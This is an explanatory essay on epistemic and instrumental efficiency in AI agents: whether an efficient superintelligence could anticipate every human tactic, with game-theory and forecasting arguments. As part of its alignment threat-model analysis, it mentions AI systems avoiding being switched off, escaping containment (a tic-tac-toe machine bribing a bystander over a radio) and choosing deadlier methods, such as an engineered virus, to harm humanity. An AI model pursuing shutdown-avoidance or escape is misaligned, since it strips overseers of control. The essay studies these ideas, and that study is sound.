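# Epistemic and instrumental efficiency as a route to superhuman planning, and its limits

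## What does it mean for an agent to be efficient?

An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person or group when they cannot predict in which direction its estimates are wrong. It is instrumentally efficient relative to them when they cannot name a strategy that serves its goals better than the one it chose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out both ideas in the mid-2010s on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI alignment (the study of how to give AI systems the goals their makers intend). He used them to argue that an agent efficient relative to all of human civilisation could use any tactic a human can think of and would anticipate any tactic a human has thought of.

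### Agents, goals and domains

An agent is a system that forms beliefs and chooses actions in pursuit of goals. People are agents, and chess programs are agents within their game. Yudkowsky's *Standard agent properties* describes an idealised agent. It has a model of the world that assigns probabilities to what might be true, and it revises the model as it makes observations. Its utility function gives every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes it prefers. The agent compares actions by their expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Utilities have to be numbers, not just a ranking of outcomes, because the agent multiplies them by probabilities.

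Suppose a courier loses one unit of utility for each minute on the road. The main road always takes 30 minutes. The back road takes 20 minutes with probability 0.8 and 90 minutes with probability 0.2, which averages 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34 minutes. The main road therefore has the higher expected utility (−30 against −34), even though the back road is quicker on four days out of five.

No real agent can calculate the expected utility of every action open to it. Yudkowsky calls such agents bounded, and notes that outside very simple cases they never reach the maximum expected utility. A bounded agent picks the best option among those it has examined, as judged by a model that may be inaccurate, so someone else could find a better one.

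A domain is the class of problems within which one compares two agents. Chess is a domain, and so is the short-term movement of share prices; the "real-world domain" includes everything. The comparison depends heavily on where one draws the domain's boundary. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* illustrates this with noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). A player can explore the abstract game completely. Against a live opponent, one might also bribe or distract the other player, so the list of possible moves has no obvious end. An agent that plays the abstract game perfectly can therefore still do very badly against a live opponent.

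### Errors that nobody can foresee

The standard illustration of epistemic efficiency, from Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, is estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. People should not assume that even a vastly intelligent machine would know this number exactly, but they also should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. The machine could follow any reasoning that led them to expect the overestimate, and would then lower its estimate by the same 10%. The estimate will still be wrong after such corrections, but people will not be able to predict whether it is too high or too low.

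Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, retold the example in *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their version, technologically advanced aliens visit Earth and estimate the hydrogen in the Sun. It would be odd to predict that their estimate will be about 10% low because they will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are. A human can think of that point in a few seconds, so the aliens can too.

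The definition rules out directional bias, meaning an error whose sign somebody can know beforehand, but it allows large errors. On a subject where nobody has any evidence, an efficient agent's estimate may be off by a factor of a thousand, provided that no observer could have told whether it would be too high or too low. The idea comes from economics, where the efficient-market hypothesis makes a similar claim about prices in heavily traded markets.

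The hydrogen argument assumes that the agent is able to think of the correction at all. Arbital states this as an implicit requirement that the agent always be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as the model of any human or human institution. If the true hypothesis were sometimes one that people could consider and the agent could not, people would sometimes make the better forecast, however quickly or thoroughly the agent evaluated the hypotheses it had.

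### Plans that nobody can improve

Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to actions instead of estimates. The agent's strategy must do at least as well, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of within the same domain. Arbital's definition uses the phrase "utility or expected utility", but only expected utility gives a workable test. A passer-by who tells the courier to take the back road will turn out to be right four days in five, yet the courier's choice of the main road is not a mistake, because it had the higher expected utility given the information available.

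When Magnus Carlsen, a former world chess champion, makes a move that looks bad to an ordinary opponent, the opponent should look at the board again and ask what Carlsen saw. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this reaction as the mark of efficiency, and adds that being the better player is not enough to warrant it. Someone moderately stronger than you will usually beat you but will still sometimes make a blunder that you correctly recognise. The gap has to be so wide that when a move looks wrong to you, the likelier explanation is a mistake in your own analysis.

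Carlsen's example also shows that efficiency is always relative to an observer. He is efficient relative to most chess players, but not relative to Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, which can find moves he should have made. An amateur using Stockfish on a phone is a different observer from the same amateur alone, so the companion's claim about Carlsen covers only players without such help.

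From the definition Yudkowsky draws a rule for arguing about what a capable agent would do. His usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only goal is that there should be as many paperclips as possible. Somebody predicts that the machine will follow plan X, which would yield M paperclips on average. You can think of a plan Y that would yield N, and N is larger than M. If the machine is instrumentally efficient relative to you, then one of three things holds:

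- the machine will not follow X;
- it will follow X, because Y has a flaw that you missed;
- it will follow X, because X yields more than you reckoned.

The machine may still not follow Y, because there may be a plan Z, which you have not thought of, that beats them both. The rule limits which mistakes an observer can expect from the agent, but gives almost no information about what the agent will do instead.

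In practice, Arbital recommends the shorter answer that the machine would not do X, because Y would produce more paperclips. The other two possibilities are real, but X usually came up only because somebody proposed it, and searching it for hidden merits gives a weak suggestion more attention than it deserves. The companion's example is the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which a machine ordered to bring about world peace decides to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky and dropping it like a meteor. In December 2024, Yudkowsky and Soares asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, whether Ultron had more effective methods available. It returned a long list that included an engineered virus. An agent with Ultron's goal that was at least as good at planning as a 2024 chatbot would have chosen a more effective method than dropping a city.

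The short answer is reliable only when the human can reliably compare X and Y. The human clearly can in the Ultron case, but often can't in chess. An amateur who says Stockfish will never play X, because Y wins a knight, will often be wrong because Y loses the game six moves later. Before the agent acts, a plausible Y is a reason to think X unlikely. Once the agent has played X, the observer has to conclude that he misjudged one of the two plans. He may also have misjudged the agent's preferences or available options, which the rule takes as given, and so see a blunder where there is none.

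As with estimates, the definition implicitly requires that the agent be able to think of every useful strategy that humans can, which means searching a space of plans at least as wide as theirs.

### The time machine

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* describes a paperclip maximiser as a mindless device connected to an output channel. For every possible output, the device looks ahead to see how many paperclips the future would contain, then emits the output that leads to the most. People tend to picture such an agent as a person instead, and imagine persuading it that humans are productive and that it would get more paperclips by trading with them than by turning them into paperclips. The device can't be persuaded, because it has no mind to change. It would trade if trade led to the most paperclips, and otherwise a speech about human productivity would matter only if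 it changed the number of paperclips.

The metaphor parallels the hydrogen example. An efficient agent's choices are statistically unbiased as far as the observer can tell. A chess program from 1985 might lose to a decent amateur, who could say that it "likes to move its queen", meaning that it moved the queen more often than winning required. By 2015, an unaided amateur could no longer describe a program this way. The program moved a pawn when that was likely to win, and the amateur could find no other tendency in its play.

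Arbital also warns against using the time machine as a guide to how powerful an efficient agent would be. A time machine could break a 4096-bit encryption key at once, because it would see which key works. A machine that has to compute the key may be unable to do so in any reasonable time. It could still be efficient, since no human knows of a way to find the key either. An efficient agent must do at least as well as its observers can think of doing, but the definition leaves open how much better it does.

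### The ladder of ability

Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* lists "efficient" as one level on a scale and dates the levels mostly by the history of computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing its operators cannot do | Chess programs in 1966, against a master |
| Infrahuman | Weaker, but with some surprising moves | Chess programs in 1986, against a master |
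| Par-human | Wins some and loses some | A home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally able people | Chess programs just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess programs in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing | Chess programs around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above any human, or wins in ways that shock experts | First signs in Go, 2017 |
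| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Draughts (checkers) programs in 2007 |

Most uses of the word "superhuman" don't require a machine to always win. Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent*, last revised in June 2016, calls a machine "weakly superhuman" if it beats all humans most of the time. The word is more useful when it means better than the best humans on average, because most of the difficulty lies in the gap between that and efficiency. A machine is strongly superhuman but not efficient if its play astonishes masters but has odd weak spots, where it makes moves that the same masters can see are wrong.

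An agent can also be efficient without being superhuman. Anyone can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw. A machine that plays perfectly is optimal, and it is also efficient, since nobody can name a better move. But it is not superhuman, because it does no better than a child who has learned to play perfectly. This is why Yudkowsky defines a superintelligence as a system that is, in every cognitive domain, either strongly superhuman or at least optimal. Without the second option, no machine could qualify, because none can be superhuman at noughts and crosses.

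The table's date for efficient chess is shaky. It rests on the observation that teams of a human and a program had begun to lose to programs playing alone, a claim marked as needing a citation. According to Arbital's main page on efficiency, however, chess programs were far stronger than any human, but their apparent mistakes could still be real ones. The two statements apply slightly different tests. A human adviser who raises ten false alarms for each real error may add nothing on average but still catches some real errors.

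In a comment on the same page, a reader tries to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient. The reader assumes that an AI system corrects any bias it knows it has, and that a superintelligence is by definition better than humans at every task, including predicting the errors left in its own estimates. If humans could predict one of those errors, the superintelligence could too, and would already have corrected it, so no such error can exist. But this argument uses "better" in two senses, better on average and better in every case. A system may predict its own errors better than humans do on average and still miss a few that they would catch. Ruling out those few requires assuming that the system catches every error humans catch, which is the efficiency the argument was meant to prove.

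### Origin and wording of the thesis

Arbital was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia. According to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, the project ended in 2017, and LessWrong's staff later worked with MIRI to move Arbital's public pages to LessWrong, a discussion site on rationality and AI. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles*, a reading list by the LessWrong team, dates the writing to "circa 2015-2017" and includes efficiency among the collection's lesser-known ideas. The thesis appears in the list of advanced agent properties, which existed by 16 January 2017, when Yudkowsky referred readers to it in *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

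The 2025 companion keeps the idea but calls it relative efficiency. Yudkowsky and Soares regret that economists chose the word "efficient", because people take it to mean that markets are wise or just, when the claim is only that certain prices are hard to exploit. In their definition, Alice is epistemically efficient relative to Bob, within a domain, if Bob cannot predict any of the ways in which she is mistaken there. She is instrumentally efficient relative to him if he cannot predict any of the ways in which she fails to steer events towards her goals. Read strictly, this second definition is harder to meet than Arbital's, which requires only that Bob cannot offer a better strategy. If Bob knew that Alice's building projects always run over budget but had no better plan, she would meet Arbital's definition and fail the newer one.

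In the thesis, the observer is human civilisation, meaning all people together with their institutions, markets and tools. That is a far harder standard than the best single human. A chess program that no grandmaster could correct unaided might still fall short, because civilisation has Stockfish. The thesis also doesn't specify a domain. Arbital elsewhere calls an agent simply "efficient" if it is efficient relative to all humanity in all domains, and a conclusion about any tactic at all seems to need that sense.

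According to an entry in Arbital's list of thresholds at which an AI system would begin to raise new problems for its makers, epistemic and instrumental efficiency relative to human civilization is sufficient, though not necessary, for an AI to do five things. It could "deploy at least any tactic a human can think of" and "anticipate any tactic a human has thought of". It would see whatever logic humans can see in a convergent instrumental strategy, a step that helps with almost any goal, such as gathering resources or avoiding being switched off. Where people hope that some chain of reasoning will lead the AI to cooperate, it would find any strange alternative that a human could find. It would also have every other property on the list that a human has.

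## Would an efficient agent anticipate every human tactic?

Anticipating a tactic can mean having considered it, giving it a probability free of predictable bias, or foreseeing that it will be the one used. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has considered that the ball may go left, and may know that this striker shoots left six times in ten, but can still dive the wrong way. Efficiency would prepare an agent in the same way, but would not let it know in advance which tactic humans will use.

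### The argument step by step

Arbital lists the thesis without a proof. The definitions suggest the following one, in which T stands for a tactic that a human might use for or against the agent's aims:

1. The agent is efficient relative to human civilisation in every domain.
2. Some human has thought of T.
3. If the agent could not conceive of T, somebody who knew of T could predict an error in its estimates or name a better plan than the one it chose.
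4. So the agent can conceive of T, and takes it into account.
5. If people could tell that the agent's probability for T was too high, or too low, the agent would not be efficient.
6. So nobody can tell in which direction its probability for T is wrong.
7. An agent whose probabilities are free of predictable bias knows which tactic a human will use.
8. So the agent foresees T whenever a human is about to use it.

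The argument works, with some trimming, as far as line 6. Line 7 is false.

Suppose an efficient agent runs a bank's security. If it could not conceive of a thief posing as a fire inspector, anyone who knew the trick could predict that it would underestimate the risk of a break-in. An efficient agent must therefore be able to conceive of the trick. Being superhuman would not guarantee this, since people have beaten superhuman Go programs with tactics the programs misjudged.

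An efficient agent must have considered the tactics that would make a difference to it, but these are fewer than all the tactics people have thought of. For example, somebody may have thought of walking into a vault dressed as a giraffe. An agent that never considered this loses nothing if it has a rule such as "admit nobody without a pass", which applies equally to someone in a giraffe costume and to a fire inspector. Nobody could use the omission to correct the agent's estimates or improve its plans.

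Line 7 wrongly treats a fair probability as a confident one. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives a simple example from chess. If a program has 20 legal moves and an observer gives each of them 5%, the observer is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that moves given 5% occur 5% of the time. An efficient agent's forecast would have to be better than this, because anyone who knew chess could see that 5% is too high for a move that gives away the queen. But after all such corrections, four sensible moves might remain with about 25% each. Nobody could improve on that forecast from the same position, and the agent still would not know which move the program would make.

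The other half of the thesis, that the agent could deploy any tactic a human can think of, also needs qualifying. Arbital compares strategies "given the options the agent has available". An agent that can only send text can't shake a voter's hand as a human canvasser can, but it can still be efficient. It only has to use its own options, which might include paying someone to shake hands, at least as well as any human could advise.

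### What a human knows and the agent does not

A woman flips a coin, looks at it and puts a cup over it. An agent that hasn't seen the coin gives heads a probability of 0.5. She saw heads, so she knows that 0.5 is too low. Taken literally, the definition makes the agent inefficient relative to her. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the agent lacks information that she has.

The definition has two readings. On the all-evidence reading, no person could predict a bias in an efficient agent's estimates, even using everything that person knows. On the same-evidence reading, no person could predict a bias using only evidence the agent also has.

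The strength of the thesis depends on which reading we choose. Suppose a man has firmly decided to use tactic T tomorrow and has told nobody. He knows that any probability below 1 is too low. An agent that is efficient relative to him on the all-evidence reading must therefore give T a probability of 1, and so foresee his choice. The all-evidence reading thus implies the strongest form of the thesis without line 7. But it requires the agent to know every human secret from the start, which is impossible for an agent that has to learn about the world through cameras, documents and conversations.

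The same-evidence reading describes what an agent might achieve by thinking well, and Yudkowsky's examples fit it better. In the hydrogen example, people cannot foresee an overestimate because the agent can repeat their reasoning. That explanation fails if their prediction depends on an observation the agent never made. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky compares outguessing a superintelligence to predicting a 20% rise in Microsoft's share price six months ahead "without any private information". He wouldn't need that condition if efficiency covered private information. Arbital's summary of the concept refers to errors that an observer can "systematically" predict, but that word doesn't exclude the woman with the coin, because she can repeat her trick many times.

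The definition therefore needs the same-evidence reading, which limits the thesis to what an agent could work out from the evidence it has. This is still a strong claim. If a plan leaves traces in purchases, messages or travel, an efficient agent learns at least as much from them as any human investigator with the same files. It also knows that people keep secrets, and allows for them. Over a thousand flips, its probability of 0.5 for heads will be about right on average, although the woman knows each time whether it is too high or too low. Much of what agents don't know is not secret, such as a lorry driver's knowledge of which lane floods in spring.

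A human who openly uses a secret tends to give it away. If the woman says "your number is too low", the agent learns something about the coin. Robert Aumann proved a general result of this kind, which *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises. If two rational agents start with the same probabilities and update them correctly on evidence, and their current probabilities are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those probabilities must be equal. The same paper notes doubts about how far this applies in practice, because people may start from different probabilities and it is hard to make honest estimates common knowledge. In a conflict, honesty is the bigger obstacle, because the woman can say "too low" after seeing tails, and an agent that knows she might do so learns little from her remark.

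### Choosing a tactic by dice

A human can also create a secret on purpose by letting chance decide what he does. Suppose he has to carry a message past the agent by route A or route B. When unguarded, route A succeeds 80% of the time and route B 40%. The agent can guard only one route, and a guarded route always fails. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice.

| Human's chance of success | Agent guards A | Agent guards B |
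|---|---|---|
| Human takes A | 0% | 80% |
| Human takes B | 40% | 0% |

If the human always takes road A because it is better than road B, an agent that understands him will guard A, and he will always fail. If he expects this and switches to B, an agent that understands him a little better will guard B.

The way out is to take A with some probability p and B with probability 1 − p. If the agent guards B, the human succeeds only when he has taken A, so his chance is 0.8p. If the agent guards A, his chance is 0.4(1 − p). Raising p improves one of these figures and worsens the other, so the lower of the two is as high as possible when they are equal:

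0.8p = 0.4(1 − p), which gives 1.2p = 0.4, so p = 1/3.

The human should therefore roll a die, taking A on a one or a two and B on anything else. His chance of success is 0.8 × 1/3 = 26.7% if the agent guards B, and 0.4 × 2/3 = 26.7% if it guards A. It is still 26.7% if the agent chooses at random which road to guard. He takes the better road less often because the agent has more reason to guard it. If he tossed a fair coin instead, an agent that knew this would guard A and reduce his chance to 20%.

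The same calculation works from the agent's side. If it guards A with probability q, the human gets 0.8(1 − q) by taking A and 0.4q by taking B. These are equal, at 26.7%, when q = 2/3. So the human can guarantee himself at least 26.7%, and the agent can make sure that he gets no more. In 1928 John von Neumann proved the minimax theorem, which states that these two figures are always equal when two players have finitely many options and one side's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum game).

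Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes* applies the idea to Holmes's flight from Professor Moriarty by train. Each man can guess what the other is thinking, what the other guesses he is thinking, and so on without end. Von Neumann's method is to assume that the opponent will see through any reasoning, and to limit the damage. In Conan Doyle's story, Holmes gets out at an intermediate station while Moriarty goes on to Dover. In von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's solution, Holmes gets out early with a probability of 60%.

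The agent in the route game may understand the human perfectly, including his use of the die, and so give route A a probability of exactly one third. It has considered both routes, and its probabilities contain no error that anyone could predict before the roll. No one can suggest a better way to place a single guard than covering A two times in three. The agent is therefore efficient in this game, but it doesn't know which route the human will take, and he still gets through about one time in four.

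His protection depends on the die, and his chance of success is zero if the agent can see it. People who try to choose at random in their heads tend to fall into patterns, which an agent with a good model of people could find. Suppose he keeps the same overall odds but chooses in a way that lets the agent guess correctly nine times in ten, whichever route he takes. He then succeeds only when the agent guesses wrong, and his chance falls to 0.1 × (1/3 × 0.8 + 2/3 × 0.4) = 5.3%.

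### Foreseeing a tactic and being able to stop it

The calculation also assumes that the agent has only one guard. With two, it could cover both routes and reduce the human's chance from 26.7% to zero. It could also demolish a bridge on route B the night before and then guard A. Either way, the agent wins by changing the available options, without predicting the human's choice any better.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives an extreme example in which a machine playing noughts and crosses makes its transistors act as a radio, reaches the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its human opponent. A figure like 26.7% is a guarantee only if the list of options is complete.

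Humans can also add options. If the human finds a third route that is as good as B, while the agent still has only one guard, he should take A with probability 0.2 and each of the others with probability 0.4. His chance of success then rises to 32% whichever route the agent guards, even if the agent knows all about the third route.

An agent can foresee a tactic exactly and still be unable to stop it. A chess player may see that checkmate is two moves away and have no move that prevents it. If the player is efficient, nobody could have given them better advice in that position, but the position may still be lost. Arbital describes machines that win from a very poor start, such as a Go program that gives the world's best player a two-stone advantage. It attributes these wins to strongly superhuman ability, a separate property from efficiency.

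### Can two good predictors predict each other?

In the route game both sides know what success is worth. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) showed that the problem gets harder when they don't know each other's tastes. In its example, two people, A and B, each turn a penny heads or tails up once a day. If the pennies match, B buys A an ice cream (for two heads) or a milk shake (for two tails). If they differ, A buys B a coke or a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each treat.

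B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and tails would come next. A wants to match, so A plays tails. But if B is good at predicting A, she plays heads, and A's forecast is wrong. They can both forecast well only if at least one of them is choosing at random. A strictly rational player does that only when both options are worth exactly the same to her. If B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127, for example, her preferences over the four possible outcomes must give heads and tails exactly the same expected value at that probability. Her preferences were fixed before the game began, and the probability that they meet this condition is zero, so on any given day at least one player is forecasting badly.

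Foster and Young's theorem extends this to players who plan ahead, and it holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn. In the games it covers, at least one player never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of that player's forecasts doesn't shrink to zero. Because these forecasts are probabilities, the agent might fail to learn even how likely each human tactic is.

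The theorem, however, requires that all the players be perfectly rational, and it does not establish which of them will fail to predict correctly. An agent facing an ordinary person might predict that person well indefinitely, while the person predicts the agent badly. When the agent is the one that fails, the person sees its error by relying on private knowledge of her own tastes and intentions. On the same-evidence reading, such an error does not count against the agent's efficiency.

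*Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games* (Ismail, 2022) proves a related result that doesn't involve learning. Players cannot in general all know one another to be both rational and correct, where a "correct" belief matches the probabilities with which the others choose. Suppose two friends want to meet, but each prefers a different place. The first reasons that the second will correctly foresee her choice and come along, so she goes to her own favourite. The second reasons the same way and goes to his, so they cannot both be right. In two-player zero-sum games the contradiction disappears, since each player can use the probabilities that minimax prescribes and know that the other does the same. The human and the agent in the route game can therefore both hold exactly correct beliefs about each other's probabilities. Where interests partly overlap, as they do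 in most dealings between people, at least one side may have to be wrong.

### A limit on superhuman machines

Ismail (2024), in *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, later used game theory to prove that four assumptions about a human and a machine cannot all hold, although any three can. Three are that the human is rational, has access to the machine's strategy and is strategically unpredictable. The fourth is that the machine is superhuman at every game, including those in which both sides can gain or lose together as well as contests like chess. According to King's College London's *Study examines the framework guiding development and regulation of AI* (2024), no such machine can exist if the human meets all three conditions. If the human fails any one of them, a machine may outperform the human in every possible game.

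The route game gives a feel for the three human conditions:

- **Without rationality,** the human might go on taking A because it is the better road, and the agent would stop him every time.
- **Without unpredictability,** the agent would know his route each day, and no choice of odds would help him.
- **Without access,** he could still roll his die and keep his 26.7%, but he would miss the agent's mistakes. If it guarded A every day, he could succeed 40% of the time by taking B, provided he knew.

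Losing access does little harm in this case because the game is zero-sum. In other games, the payoff a player can guarantee himself may be far lower than what he could get by knowing what the machine will do.

The theorem assumes that humans are unpredictable, so it can't settle whether machines can predict them. It does imply that if a superhuman machine faced a rational human who knew its strategy, that human would have to be predictable. Ismail's machine also has to outperform the human in every game, which efficiency doesn't require. An efficient agent only has to play so that no human could suggest a better strategy for it, and the agent in the route game does this while still losing more than a quarter of the time.

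A reader's comment on Arbital tries to prove that a superintelligence must be efficient, but the proof fails because a better critic can still miss errors that a worse one catches. Suppose a system has made 100 mistakes and can spot 90 of them on review, while human critics can spot 60. If only 55 of those 60 are among the system's 90, humans can spot five mistakes that the system misses. The proof requires the system to spot all 60.

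If the system had access to the human critics' judgements and learned when to trust them, it could correct the other five as well. The reader's proof doesn't include this route to efficiency. But people who plan to exploit an error will keep it to themselves, which leaves the system in the same position as the agent facing the covered coin.

### What humans can predict about a smarter agent

When humans try to predict a smarter agent, they may be unable to guess its next move and yet be fairly sure of the outcome. Arbital calls this Vingean uncertainty, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge had tried to write a story about the first human with artificially raised intelligence, and the editor John Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write that story.

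According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in domains too complicated for perfect play. Anyone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers therefore had to give up the ability to foresee its moves unaided. They still knew that it would try to win, and as the program got stronger, they had more reason to expect it to win.

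An observer can be confident about the result of a game without being able to predict the moves. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. At each turn, the observer writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each possible move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random with those probabilities. The observer's forecast for the next move is therefore the same for both players, but the observer expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. When Deep Blue plays a move the observer gave a 2% chance, its search probably found a strength that the observer missed. When RandomBlue plays the same move, it is probably just a poor move. Someone with unlimited time to calculate could derive the result of the game from their forecasts of the moves, but a human has to judge the result separately, from what they know about the player's skill.

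This kind of knowledge doesn't always require knowing what the agent wants. In an example from Arbital, people find a huge alien machine containing superconducting cables. They could guess that the cables carry electrical power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. How confidently people can predict results depends on the domain. A human who knows perfect play in noughts and crosses can foresee everything that matters about a perfect opponent's moves, but in the route game the most anyone can predict is a success rate.

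Humans may also fail to anticipate an agent in the weakest sense, by never having considered its tactic. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. In the stronger version, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not recognise its plan as a good one even if they saw it. For example, people in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with river water, but they would not have understood a drawing of an air conditioner because they did not know the physics that makes it work.

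Surprising strategies alone are not evidence that a program is more intelligent than people. It may search a part of the possibilities that people find hard to think about, and so find strange strategies while being worse than people overall. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about programs doing surprising things fit this description.

Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned the reasoning about Deep Blue into a formal-looking proof. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person could accurately predict its decisions.

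The proof supports less than it seems to. It concerns only predicting decisions "precisely and consistently", and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than random guessing, though somebody who foresaw nine moves in ten might lose every game because of the tenth. Predicting an agent's decisions also doesn't make a person equally smart if the predictions come from something other than the person's own thinking. If a superintelligence published its timetable and kept to it, readers could easily predict what it would do without being any smarter. A reader of Arbital raises a similar objection, that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and arrive at each of its moves. This would take impossibly long by hand, but a person with a second copy of the program could do it quickly. The proof therefore supports something close to Vinge's Principle, that in a complicated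 domain nobody can work out a much smarter agent's every move by unaided thought.

Yampolskiy also reports views that sound contrary to his own. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought people could predict that a superintelligence would spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and that its values would shape whatever it reached. Michael Nielsen argued that the laws of physics let people rule out some futures. Both claims concern broad results, so they could be right even if nobody can foresee the steps in between. Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, but his proof is not enough to show this. For example, Deep Blue's programmers could make sure that every move was legal without being able to predict which moves it would make.

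Even if the proof were sound, it would not support the thesis about human tactics, because showing that people cannot fully predict a superintelligence does not imply that a superintelligence can fully predict people. The human with the die is no smarter than the agent, yet the agent can't tell which route he will take. Yampolskiy's paper opens with a 2008 remark by Yudkowsky that distinguishes the creative unpredictability of intelligence from the noise of a random number generator. The human's unpredictability is noise. Rolling the die guarantees him at least a 26.7% chance of success, but no more than that if the agent guards the routes in the right proportions.

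## Can efficiency be defined mathematically and achieved by a real computer?

For forecasts, a single equation can express efficiency. Let Y be 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't, let p be the agent's probability for the event, and let s be anything the observer can compute from evidence the agent also has. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to the observer if, for every such s,

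E[Y − p | s] = 0.

E is the expected value, so the equation means that the average gap between outcome and forecast is zero in whichever cases the observer picks out.

The equation also removes an ambiguity in what it means to predict the "direction" of an error. When an agent gives an event a 30% chance, anyone can predict that the forecast will probably be too high, because seven times in ten the event won't happen. But the forecast is too high by only 0.3 in those seven cases, and too low by 0.7 in the other three. These errors cancel (7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7), so there is no bias to correct.

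### Testing an agent against a human

Suppose an agent assigns a 30% probability to each of 1,000 events, and 300 of them happen, so its forecasts are calibrated. But before anyone knows the outcomes, a human judges that 200 of the events are more likely than that, and 90 of those 200 (45%) happen.

The average gap on the flagged questions, called the residual, is 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. If 30% had been the correct probability for these questions, the standard error of the observed frequency would have been √(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032. The residual is about 4.6 times as large, and chance alone would produce a gap of that size only a few times in a million.

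The Brier score, the mean squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, measures how much the correction helps. On the flagged questions, a forecast of 0.30 scores 0.45 × 0.7² + 0.55 × 0.3² = 0.2700. A forecast of 0.45 scores 0.45 × 0.55² + 0.55 × 0.45² = 0.2475. The correction improves the score by 0.0225 per flagged question, which is the square of the residual, so the agent is not efficient relative to this human. Only 26.25% of the other 800 events happened, so the agent's good overall record came from two errors that cancelled out.

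The test is easy to misuse. Trying thousands of ways to flag questions will turn up one with a large residual by luck, so the human has to commit to a list in advance. If all 200 questions depend on one election, they amount to a single observation. Under the same-evidence reading of the definition, the result doesn't count against the agent if the human relied on private information.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) points out that experts can add information to a program's forecasts even when their own predictions are poor. A doctor who greatly overestimates every patient's risk may still rank two similar patients correctly, and a program could use the ranking while ignoring the estimates.

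### Prices that no trader can exploit without limit

The equation assumes that the agent already has sensible probabilities, but ordinary probability theory doesn't supply them for mathematical questions. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies it, as it does every other truth of arithmetic. Under the laws of probability, a statement must be at least as probable as any statement that implies it. A reasoner who obeyed these laws would therefore have to be as certain of every digit of π as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating any. A planner has the same problem whenever it must guess what a long computation will produce.

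*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaced these laws with a condition borrowed from markets. A reasoner's probability for a claim becomes the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true. Each day, a slow proof process publishes more theorems, and the reasoner publishes new prices. *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents this as one answer to the problem of uncertainty about logic.

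The critics are traders, which are programs that take in the history of prices and issue orders to buy and sell. A trader's running time on day n must be at most a polynomial in n, such as n³ steps, so it may compute for longer each day but not exponentially longer. Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has spent at most $5 by then, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a trader exploits a market when, as here, its possible losses are limited but its gains are not. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits its prices.

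The limit on losses is essential. Without it, a gambler who kept raising the stakes to recover earlier losses would count as having found a mistake in the prices. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed enforces the limit as follows:

1. It lists all polynomial-time traders, and for every trader and every whole number of dollars b it makes a copy whose orders it scales down so that the copy can never lose more than b.
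2. It combines the copies into one "trading firm", in which the copy of trader number k with budget b has the weight 2^−(k+b). With these weights, the whole firm can never lose more than $2.
3. On day n, a "market maker" takes the firm's trading strategy and searches for prices at which the firm would gain at most 2^−n dollars, however the claims turn out.

The firm's gains over all days therefore add up to less than $1. If any trader could exploit the prices, the firm's fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited profits would exceed this limit, so no trader can.

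Suitable prices exist because the rules require orders to change continuously with prices. If the firm would buy a share at one price and sell it at a higher one, then at some price in between it does neither. Without this rule, a trader could profit at any price from a claim that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. The trader would buy the claim below 50 cents and sell it otherwise.

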